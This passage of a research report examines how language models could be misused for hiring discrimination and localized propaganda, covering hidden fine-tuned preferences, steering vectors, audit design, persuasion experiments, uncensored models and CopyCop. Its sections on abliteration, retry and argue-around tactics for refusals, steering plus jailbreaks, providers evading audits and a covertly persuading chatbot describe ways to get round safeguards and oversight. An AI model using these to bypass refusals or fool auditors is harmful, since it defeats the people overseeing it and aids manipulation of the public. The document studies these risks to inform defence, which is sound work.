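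Fine-tuning can also give a model a hidden preference. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model to prefer the soft drink Fanta, using data that never mentioned it. An automated auditor that didn't know what to look for found the preference in only 33% of its sessions. The researchers then trained a small add-on that made the original model imitate the altered one. The add-on exaggerated the preference, and the auditor found it in every session.

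Unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves a model's weights unchanged, so an investigator can't detect it by comparing them with the published ones. But the vector has to be stored somewhere, and a program has to add it to the model's activations. Anyone who can inspect the running system can find both, and so can the engineers who maintain it. A race vector in a hiring tool would also be harder to explain innocently than a vague prompt about reliable candidates.

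Auditors can use steering as well. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports a test on models trained to conceal some behavior. An automated investigator found the behavior 83–91% of the time when it could steer the model toward honesty, compared with 42–44% without steering. Steering requires access to the weights, which an outside applicant or regulator may not have.

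The concealment argument is much weaker if an investigator tests the decisions themselves rather than checking only prompts, weights and explanations.

### Testing with matched applications

In a matched-application test, the tester submits pairs of applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name, and compares the results. The method comes from field studies in which economists sent employers such pairs of résumés. The test needs no access to the model and works the same way whether the bias comes from a rule, a prompt, the weights or a steering vector.

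Only pairs with different outcomes provide evidence of a gap. If n₁ pairs favor one group and n₂ favor the other, out of N pairs in total, then:

gap = (n₁ − n₂) / N

z = (n₁ − n₂) / √(n₁ + n₂)

A z above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if chance alone decided which candidate won. Suppose a tester submits 1,000 pairs, and 65 favor group A while 15 favor group B. The gap is 5 points and z is 5.6, so chance is a very poor explanation. With 100 pairs and the same rates, only about 8 pairs would differ and z would be about 1.8, too low to be confident. It is therefore easier to test a tool that screens many applications than a small employer that rarely hires.

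The test has to cover the system employers use. Testing the downloaded model would miss a vector that the company adds later, and testing with a plain prompt could miss a gap that appears only with realistic company details. In Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment, matched applications showed no gap because nobody was steering the model at the time, so even when a test finds no gap, someone could still create one by steering the model.

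The tester also needs to know which groups to compare. In hiring, race, gender and nationality are obvious candidates. Nationality takes more care because names are an imperfect sign of it. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) found that replacing stated nationalities with typical names reduced models' stereotyped errors but did not eliminate them. A test that varies only names could understate the bias, so some pairs should also vary birthplace or citizenship. Removing such details from real applications may not prevent discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that hiring tools can disadvantage groups even without data on protected characteristics.

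Steering may leave other signs. Hashmi and colleagues found that their attack made the model answer "can't tell" less often and give more unusable answers. A tester could check for both changes with a fixed set of questions, without having to guess which group the attacker had chosen.

A dishonest provider could try to recognize the test. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) describes how a platform can behave fairly during an audit and return to its usual behavior afterward. A steering vector would suit this tactic because software can switch it off for a single request, though software can also do this with a rule or a prompt. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) analyzes how vulnerable ordinary audits are to such manipulation and proposes a design meant to prevent it. A simpler precaution is to submit the matched applications through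 the normal process, spread over time, so that they look like everyone else's.

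## Whether fitting messages to a group makes them more persuasive

Propaganda, unlike a biased hiring tool, has to persuade people before it does harm. In the largest experiment on AI persuasion, fitting a model's arguments to each person added less than half a percentage point to an average effect of 8.5 points. Telling the model to use more facts added about five times as much.

Some smaller studies found larger benefits from personal data, partly because they compared the model with human opponents instead of with itself. The large trials changed the models' arguments through prompting and training, so they are only indirect evidence about steering.

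### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk with one of 19 language models. The model tried to win each participant over to a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The effect is:

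effect = average agreement after persuasion − average agreement in the control group

The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the arguments. They put the participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, or they fine-tuned models on conversations labeled with this information and nine personal details, such as age and party. They also used the same information to train a reward model, a second model that scores several possible replies by how persuasive each is likely to be, so that the system can send the best one.

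Personalization added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. Most of the other changes that the researchers examined added more:

| Change | Starting effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Reward model, closed models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Ten times more computing in training (estimate) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
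| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, the training done after a model first learns from text.

The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this pattern. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points. When the prompt asked for facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. But only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Inaccuracy itself does not seem to have increased persuasion, since telling a large Llama model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

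The result for small open models is more worrying. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Tam and Gurgurov and colleagues steered, had a persuasive effect of about 6 points before any training for persuasion. When the reward model chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, the effect rose to about 9 points, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on closed models.

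However, the reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations with real people. Someone copying the method would need that model or similar data to train another. Ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added a statistically insignificant 0.26 points. The reward model's result supports concern about open models, but the gain came from choosing better replies, not from steering.

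### Why knowing the audience adds so little

Tailoring pays only when different messages work best on different people. For an audience made up of several groups:

gain from tailoring = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

The invented example below has two messages and two groups of equal size.

| | Effect on group 1 | Effect on group 2 | Average |
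|---|---|---|---|
| Groups respond alike, message A | 9 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Groups respond alike, message B | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Groups respond differently, message A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Groups respond differently, message B | 2 | 9 | 5.5 |

Sending each group its better message produces an average effect of 9 points whether the groups respond alike or differently, but the gain is 0.5 points if they respond alike and 3.5 if they respond differently. The measured gain of 0.43 points is close to what we would expect if groups respond alike, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues take it as evidence that people differ only a little in which political arguments persuade them.

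Another possibility is that people do differ in what persuades them, but current models make poor use of personal details. The personalized reward model is partial evidence against this because it learned from how participants had responded. But it could only choose among replies the language model had already written, so a better writer might gain more from the same information.

A model can also tailor its argument during a conversation by answering the person's objections. This may be one reason why talking with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word message from it, which moved them 6.1 points. The 0.43-point figure measures the additional effect of using personal data. A social media post can't respond to its reader, so tailoring it in advance might matter more.

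### Studies that found larger gains

The best-known evidence that personal data makes messages more persuasive comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024). In the study, 820 people debated online against either GPT-4 or another person, and in some debates one side received basic facts about its opponent. These included gender, age and political affiliation, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion and deception. Participants who debated GPT-4 when it had access to their data had 81.7% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than participants who debated a human.

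An increase of 81.7% in the odds is much smaller than 81.7 percentage points. If p is the probability after a human debate, then the probability after a debate with GPT-4 is:

p′ = 1.817p / (1 − p + 1.817p)

If half of the people who debated a human had moved toward their opponent, p′ would be 64.5%, a difference of 14.5 points. Even this difference can't be compared directly with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' result, because it measures how many people moved, not how far.

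The bigger difference is that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared personalized models with models that had no personal data, while the 81.7% figure comes from comparing a personalized model with human debaters. That figure therefore combines the value of the data with any general advantage GPT-4 had. Without personal data, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and not statistically significant. This suggests that the data helped, but one result being significant and the other not doesn't show that the difference between them is significant.

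Sample size matters too. For a standard test with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of δ points, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across people. If σ is 15 points, a plausible value for changes on a 100-point scale, a study would need about 19,500 people per group to reliably detect a difference of 0.43 points. With about 200 per group, as in Salvi and colleagues' study, it could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. Small studies that find a significant effect therefore tend to overestimate it.

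Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when they matched readers' psychological traits, such as personality. The messages included advertisements for consumer products and appeals for climate action. People have probably thought less about a product than about immigration or taxes, so a change of wording may affect their opinion of it more. Studies also measure persuasion in different ways, and a gain on one measure may not appear on another. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes experiments that measured opinions on a seven-point scale, changes of mind in live debates and choices in a simulated vote.

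The best estimate is therefore that personalization makes political conversations slightly more persuasive. The larger estimates may be correct, but they measure other effects or are much less precise.

### Fitting messages to values, party and identity

Knowing someone's group identity is not quite the same as having their personal data. A propagandist may know only that someone is probably conservative and want an argument that appeals to conservative values.

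Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested something close to this on 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud. A model talked with each participant about the specific claim they had described, tailoring its argument either to information relevant to the claim or to the participant's values. Both versions reduced confidence in the claim more than a control conversation or a plain statement that the claim was false. The two versions did not differ significantly, so appealing to values brought no clear extra benefit.

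Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' eight prompts included moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the audience's own moral values. For example, a conservative might hear that protecting the environment is a matter of loyalty to the country. This prompt did worse than one that just told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, also did worse than that basic prompt. These results show how well models used the techniques in 2025, and a skilled human might do better with them.

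Voters from opposing parties also respond to the same kinds of conversation. PsyPost's news report *AI can change political opinions* describes trials in which chats of about six minutes moved American voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions moved even among strong partisans.

Some evidence suggests that party affects how people react to a position. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found, in a study of 1,523 Americans, that people moved about 6 points less when a model argued against their own party's side. The researchers had predicted no difference, and their pilot study had leaned in the opposite direction, so they want the result replicated before they rely on it. Even if the result holds, it doesn't show that writing in the voice of a fellow party member would make a message more persuasive,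 because the models differed in the position they argued, not in whom they appeared to be.

The clearest test of an identity cue compared male and female voices. An AI telephoned about 4,300 Americans, and the voices were about equally persuasive, according to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report on the trial.

These experiments fitted messages to party, values or personal details, which are weak substitutes for nationality, religion or ethnicity. A British user of a model can look up what Conservatives think about tax, but a foreigner pretending to be Turkish has to get many small things right at once. Readers might also trust an apparent member of their own ethnic or religious group in a way that no argument alone could achieve. The experiments did not test that effect, so the small gains they found don't rule it out.

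### Arguing a side and discussing a topic naturally

The earlier experiments on political directions mostly measured the positions models expressed in short texts or on questionnaires. Aldahoul and colleagues examined whether models' political leanings influence the people who talk to them.

Each participant considered proposals on gun control, immigration, the police and taxes. For each proposal, the participant either talked with a model for three minutes or had no conversation, then chose to support or oppose it. The researchers picked the models with the most liberal and most conservative measured positions on each topic. They told some of these models only to stay on the topic and behave naturally, and told others to argue a particular side. They call the second approach "explicit steering", but it is prompting, because the instruction was in the system prompt.

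Models told to argue a side moved people toward it by 10.6 percentage points more than models behaving naturally. The natural conversations had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, which was not significantly different from zero. The confidence interval excluded the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, which is evidence that any effect was smaller than that.

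A model can therefore lean to one side on a questionnaire without persuading the people who talk to it. This makes a shift in questionnaire scores, such as the one Gurgurov and colleagues produced by steering, weaker evidence of persuasive power. Such a shift might still matter if it made the model argue openly for a position.

*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found that talking with models by voice shifted participants' opinions significantly even when the models had no instructions to persuade. Participants rated an issue from −5 ("not far enough") to 5 ("too far"). Models told to argue that things had not gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 points, and those told to argue the opposite moved them by 0.38, or roughly 10 and 4 points on a 100-point scale.

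In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a model that only offered relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the reduction from a model told to persuade. Telling people that the model would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect either. The effect was detectably weaker only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments.

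These findings may conflict less than they first appear to. Most facts about a conspiracy theory are evidence against it, so a model that discusses them is already arguing one side. On gun control or taxes, a model behaving naturally can describe evidence for both sides, and its slant may be too slight to matter in three minutes.

### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with people who were competing for cash prizes, up to £1,000 for the best of the selected groups. The four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants rated their agreement with British policy positions from 0 to 100, and the comparison group talked with a model about something non-political. The researchers instructed the models to provide plenty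 of information.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching let the debaters practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching narrowed the gap slightly, but the debaters' own improvement was not statistically significant.

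The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed. A debater wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did just as well as the coached debaters. The number of claims closely predicted the average effect across human and AI persuaders.

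A propagandist would probably gain more from this kind of volume than from understanding the audience better. In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, their partner's values, or questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. This comparison uses self-reported strategies and is not a randomized test, but it agrees with Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' results.

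But more claims do not always help. In *Just the Facts*, telling the model to be brief cut the number of claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation without detectably weakening its effect. The brief model still made more claims than the slowed-down AI, so perhaps a model needs enough facts to answer the main objections, and further facts add little.

The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to act. In conversations about Save the Children, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note earlier evidence that effects on attitudes and behavior can be unrelated, and that conversations packed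 with information are less effective at producing political action. Group appeals might therefore be more useful for getting supporters to a protest than for winning over opponents.

Most of the models in these comparisons were closed, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Someone who steers a small open model to tailor messages better gives up the advantages of a stronger model, unless the stronger model would refuse to help.

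### How long the effects last, and what happens outside a survey

Most of the opinion change fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36–42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited five to ten months. Among the people who responded, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered a new choice about four and a half months later.

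These experiments paid people to hold a political conversation, but outside a survey people can talk about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic situation by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

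Eight weeks of covert arguments shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a support-or-oppose question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force their users into a persuasive conversation.

Secrecy was probably not the problem. Participants in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment also did not know that the model had instructions to take a side, and it still moved them by about 10 points. The difference is that they spent the whole conversation on the policy, while a covertly slanted chatbot has to wait for the user to raise the subject.

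The small effect over eight weeks suggests that the hidden slant Kim and colleagues warn about, which steering seems well suited to producing, would change few minds on any one policy. But the experiment covered only one economic policy, and a company could slant a chatbot on many subjects at once and for much longer.

### What the trials imply about steered text

People have judged text produced by activation steering in at least one trial. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used steering vectors to make a chatbot behave more like a friend or more like a tool. In a preliminary study, 297 people discussed emotional, political or open-ended topics with models steered at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They rated the model's warmth and coherence, and said how much they liked it and what they would pay for it.

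The trial shows that researchers can vary steering strength at random and measure how people respond. But its ratings did not measure changes in political opinion, and its vectors represented a social manner, not a nationality or political leaning. The persuasion experiments by Aldahoul and colleagues and by both of Hackenburg's teams used prompts, fine-tuning or reward models, and none altered activations.

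Their results suggest that if steering helps only by fitting a political argument to its reader, its benefit is probably close to the 0.43 points that other kinds of personalization added. At 0.30 points per checkable claim, losing one or two claims from a conversation could cancel that gain. This comparison is rough because the number of claims may not directly cause persuasion. But losing a claim or two seems likely, since the texts in the political steering experiments were mostly short and strong steering often made them repetitive.

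Steered models tend to invent facts, but this may make their messages less persuasive by a smaller margin than one would expect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants were poor at noticing false claims, and that accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equally large persuasive effects. An invented quotation could therefore persuade a reader at first, although someone might expose it later.

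Tests on models alone suggest that steering is better at changing a model's manner than at creating a believable person. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which tested Llama 3.1 8B, steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Convincingly imitating a member of a particular community takes knowledge as well as manner, so prompting may be better for that too.

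Changing how a model speaks does not guarantee different results either. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) steered AI agents in simulated negotiations with each other. The steering changed how often the agents apologized and expressed gratitude, but it did not significantly change how often they reached a deal or the price they got. People might have responded differently to the politeness.

The trials can't show how much cultural localization itself increases persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues chose issues relevant to Britain and tested messages on people in Britain, so even the arguments without personal data were probably suited to the country. The 0.43-point gain came from adding personal details to such arguments. A message that assumes American laws and customs might fail badly in Turkey, and correcting those assumptions, either by steering or by adding "I live in Turkey"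 to the prompt, could increase persuasion by far more.

Paid studies can't show whether steered text would get people's attention, because participants read whatever the model writes. Someone scrolling through social media can ignore a post that sounds foreign. If steering made posts sound more local, more people might read them even if the argument were no stronger.

Measuring whether tailoring makes posts more persuasive would require a trial in which people from the target country see posts from the same model, some steered, some prompted with the country's name and some neither. Researchers could record who stops to read, who believes the author is local and whose opinion changes. If opinions have the standard deviation of 15 points assumed earlier, about 400 people per version would be enough to detect a 3-point difference.

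## Open models with their refusals removed

Prompting is the easiest way to get tailored text, but the model may refuse. Anyone can now download an open-weight model that rarely refuses, which makes steering less necessary because a prompt is often enough.

Current models seldom refuse to argue one side of a political question, so refusals are a weak obstacle to political writing even before they are removed. The models refuse some material about nationalities and religions more often, though inconsistently.

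### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depended largely on a single direction. They calculated the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. According to Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), adding this difference made 13 models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal.

Abliteration uses this finding to edit a model's weights so that it rarely refuses. Unlike steering, the edit is permanent, and the altered model runs like any other. People also remove refusals by fine-tuning, and a model altered by either method is usually called uncensored. Young compared older and newer releases of several open models and found that the newer ones are not always harder to alter.

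One direction does not account for every kind of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the direction for safety refusals made those refusals rare, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of some other requests, such as incomplete questions and ones that treat the model as a person. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that even five directions together did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. Requests for propaganda probably trigger safety refusals, but questions about the model's own view of abortion may not, so abliteration might do less to make a model share opinions.

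### Availability and use

In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to Stokel-Walker's (2026) article for the news site Transformer, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The number of abliterated models alone grew from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 in 2026, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

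10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in uncensored models to an automated tool that appeared in late 2025. Before then, removing refusals took working knowledge of a model's internals, and people published about 89 newly uncensored models a month. Afterward, they published about 338 a month. Others then compressed and republished each model 2.4 times on average, so copies usually survive when a website deletes the original. About 41% of the models have 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Someone with no technical training can therefore use a model uncensored by someone who has that training, as Tse and colleagues expected.

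Download totals for uncensored models depend heavily on how "uncensored" is defined. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 repositories, the pages from which people download models, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper's search terms included "roleplay", so some of these models may have little to do with removing refusals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found about 179 million downloads across 11,598 models, an average of 15,461 each. But the most downloaded of these was Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model, which its developer had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Neither total measures how many people use uncensored models, since one person can download the same model many times.

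10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37%, while cybersecurity tools and document processing made up 16% each. 10a Labs used a language model to sort the projects, and it classified 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for hacking and fraud, but nobody checked its accuracy against human judgments.

10a Labs does not list propaganda among its categories. This is weak evidence of how common it is, because a covert operation has no reason to publish its code and can write posts with an ordinary chatbot. At least one operation, the Russian network CopyCop, has used uncensored models.

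### How often unaltered models refuse

Removing refusals helps a misuser only with requests that the model would have refused. If a model refuses a share r of requests, removing every refusal multiplies the number of answers by:

1 / (1 − r)

At a refusal rate of 50%, the number of answers doubles. At 7%, it rises by about 8%.

The table applies this formula to rates from four studies published in 2026. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* asked models to take one political side. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tried to draw out models' own opinions by asking directly or by arguing with them. *Framing the Narrative* gave a model a person's biography along with questions about political positions, and *Refusal Is Not Scored* tested for bias by nationality.

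| Open-weight model | Request | Refused | Possible increase in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Take one political side | 7% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Give an opinion when asked directly | 29.8% | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Respond to a user who argues | 1% or less | 1% or less |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Take a political position, given a biography | 29.7% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 | Nationality test, North Koreans | 72% | 253% |
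| Llama 3.1 | Nationality test, Americans | 33% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 and Mistral | Nationality test, both groups | 0% | 0% |

The first row is closest to what a propagandist would ask for. Closed models did not refuse much more often on the same test, with rates from 1% for GPT-5.5 to 10% for Grok 4.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro also added unrequested caveats or opposing arguments in 27% of cases, which a propagandist would have to edit out or forbid in the prompt.

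The higher political refusal rates come from questions about opinions and positions, and these refusals are easy to get around. Llama 4 Maverick almost stopped refusing when the user argued instead of asking. Retrying may also work. *Framing the Narrative* resubmitted failed prompts up to five times. If each attempt had an independent 29.7% chance of refusal, about 0.07% of prompts would fail all six times. Real attempts are not independent, so more would fail, but a user who kept trying would still get most of the answers.

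Models seem to refuse openly deceptive requests more often. Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe prompts to five unaltered models and 20 uncensored ones. On average, the unaltered models complied with 19.2% of the prompts and the uncensored models with 80.0%. Unaltered models complied with about 30% of misinformation prompts based on European rules. A propagandist can often avoid a refusal by asking for a one-sided article without calling it disinformation.

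Models sometimes comply with even explicit requests for disinformation. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,200 prompts for a fictional British campaign, covering false voting dates and invented scandals about members of Parliament. Only 3 of the 13 models tested refused more than 10% of the prompts in either category. The models that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, and they refused more often when asked to write from a right-wing perspective. These models are now old, but *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) also found that many open and closed models would attempt persuasion on harmful topics such as radicalization.

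Some models refuse requests about social groups more often than others, and refusal rates vary widely between groups. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models refused least when the target was American, Canadian or French, and most when it was Jewish or Muslim. Mexicans were always among the three nationalities that drew the most refusals. But *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of stereotypes in India, found that most models rarely refused, especially for religious stereotypes. How much someone gains from removing a model's refusals therefore depends on the model and on the group they want to attack.

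Removing refusals seems to work less well for content involving bias and stereotypes. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance rose least on prompts of this kind, and uncensored models were much less likely to comply with them than with other unsafe prompts. Sokhansanj suggests that the people who alter these models may not prioritize permitting bias.

The evidence on discriminatory decisions is a single example, in which Gemma declined when Tripathy and Buckmann told it to deny mortgages to Black applicants. An uncensored model might have obeyed, but the written instruction would still have left evidence of the discrimination.

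### Steering can weaken refusals by accident

A steering vector meant for something harmless can also change how often a model refuses. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine traits, including openness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and self-awareness, on six open models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four sizes of Qwen2.5 from 3 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests, either as plain text or with one of two simple jailbreak wordings added. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer.

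Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The largest changes came from combining steering with a jailbreak. Without a jailbreak, steering typically changed the rate by less than 15 points, but in the paper's main example, steering Qwen 14B toward self-awareness raised it from 4% to 42%. Adding a jailbreak raised it to 80%.

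Li and colleagues attribute this to the angle between each steering vector and the refusal direction. A vector that points partly away from refusal makes the model less likely to refuse, just as a vector for economic equality can push a model toward authority. On the five larger models, the cosine of this angle explained 85–91% of the variation in the vectors' effects under one of the jailbreaks. For Qwen 14B, a 0.1 decrease in the cosine was associated with a rise of about 18 points in attack success per unit of steering strength. The fit used only nine vectors per model, and it failed for the smallest model under that jailbreak.

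The researchers tested whether the overlap caused the side effect by removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the side effect by only about 15–25% on the larger models, so most of it must come from something else. Refusal may involve further directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, got better results by training a correction to find whichever part of a vector weakens refusals. They tested vectors for three traits under seven attack conditions. The table shows average attack success rates:

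| Model | No steering | Steering | Refusal direction removed from vector | Trained correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction largely preserved the intended effect of steering. It would help a company that steers its own chatbot, but someone misusing the model could leave it out.

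*Steering Externalities* (2026) found that vectors computed entirely from harmless data, including ones that made answers follow a format, also weakened refusals. Such vectors make a model more likely to begin with an agreeable or structured phrase, and safety training relies heavily on the first few words of an answer to produce a refusal.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Li and Kasneci tested culture vectors. The closest vector tested was one for opposing LGBTQ rights, which strengthened refusals. It also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so a propagandist steering toward that view could get a less useful model. Steering in the opposite direction roughly reversed such effects. A vector for Turkey or Russia could therefore weaken refusals, strengthen them or leave them unchanged, and researchers would have to measure the effect of each one.

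For someone who wants a compliant model, steering one toward an identity or culture to weaken its safeguards is a poor substitute for downloading an uncensored model. The greater risk is to organizations that steer models for good reasons. A company that adapts a chatbot to local culture could weaken the chatbot's safeguards without noticing, which would make simple jailbreaks more likely to work.

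### Compliance and competence

Removing refusals usually does limited damage to a model's writing. In Sokhansanj's test, 2.6% of the uncensored models' responses were nonsense and another 0.6% were errors, while the unaltered models produced neither. Removing refusals can also change a model in subtler ways. Young cites a study in which abliterated models made more optimistic decisions on a task that had not caused any refusals. A company that used such a model to screen applicants might accept more of them.

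A model that agrees to a task may still do it badly. In another experiment that Young cites, removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. Abliterated models also agreed to insert weaknesses into code, but their size limited their success. Sokhansanj found no link between size and compliance, and some 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as 70-billion-parameter ones. That test counted partial answers as compliance and did not measure how convincing the answers were.

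Unaltered models can already write convincing propaganda about a place that is well covered in their training data. Williams and colleagues ran experiments with 2,340 participants. For most of the models released since 2022, people failed more than half the time to tell machine-written campaign material from human writing, even when it was about particular parts of London. The experiments concerned British politics, so they do not show that the same models could write material that passes as local in Turkey.

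Abliteration also adds no knowledge of Turkey to a model, so an uncensored model probably still needs a cue about the country and may still get the customs wrong.

The choice of model also affects persuasion. Stokel-Walker found uncensored versions of some of the most capable open-weight models on Hugging Face, but running them takes hardware much more expensive than a home computer. A small model is easier to run, but before extra training, the one in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' experiment was less persuasive than GPT-4o. A propagandist who switches from a strong closed model to a small uncensored one could lose more persuasiveness than tailoring would add.

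## How propaganda operations localize their content

CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network also known as Storm-1516, fills many of its hundreds of fake news websites with articles rewritten by a language model. It appears to run its own uncensored open model, so its operators would have the access needed to steer the model toward a country or a political position, but the public evidence shows them using only ordinary written instructions.

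Most of the other operations described here used closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which outsiders can't steer. The operators localized content with prompts, data about the audience, and people or media outlets from the target country. Few of these operations reached many people, and those that did had good ways of distributing their material.

### CopyCop's websites

*CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, reports at least 200 new websites in the CopyCop network between January and September 2025. Counting another 94 aimed at Germany's election that February, the company puts the year's total at more than 300. It judges that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from a Russian organization called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise and from the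 GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

The fake news sites look local mainly because of their names. The 141 new French ones include Le Journal Normand and Actu Bretagne, and the 35 American ones include Steel City Daily and Windy City Crier. The American sites mostly carry national and international news, especially about the war in Ukraine, and Steel City Daily has little about Pittsburgh. A model rewrites these articles from real outlets.

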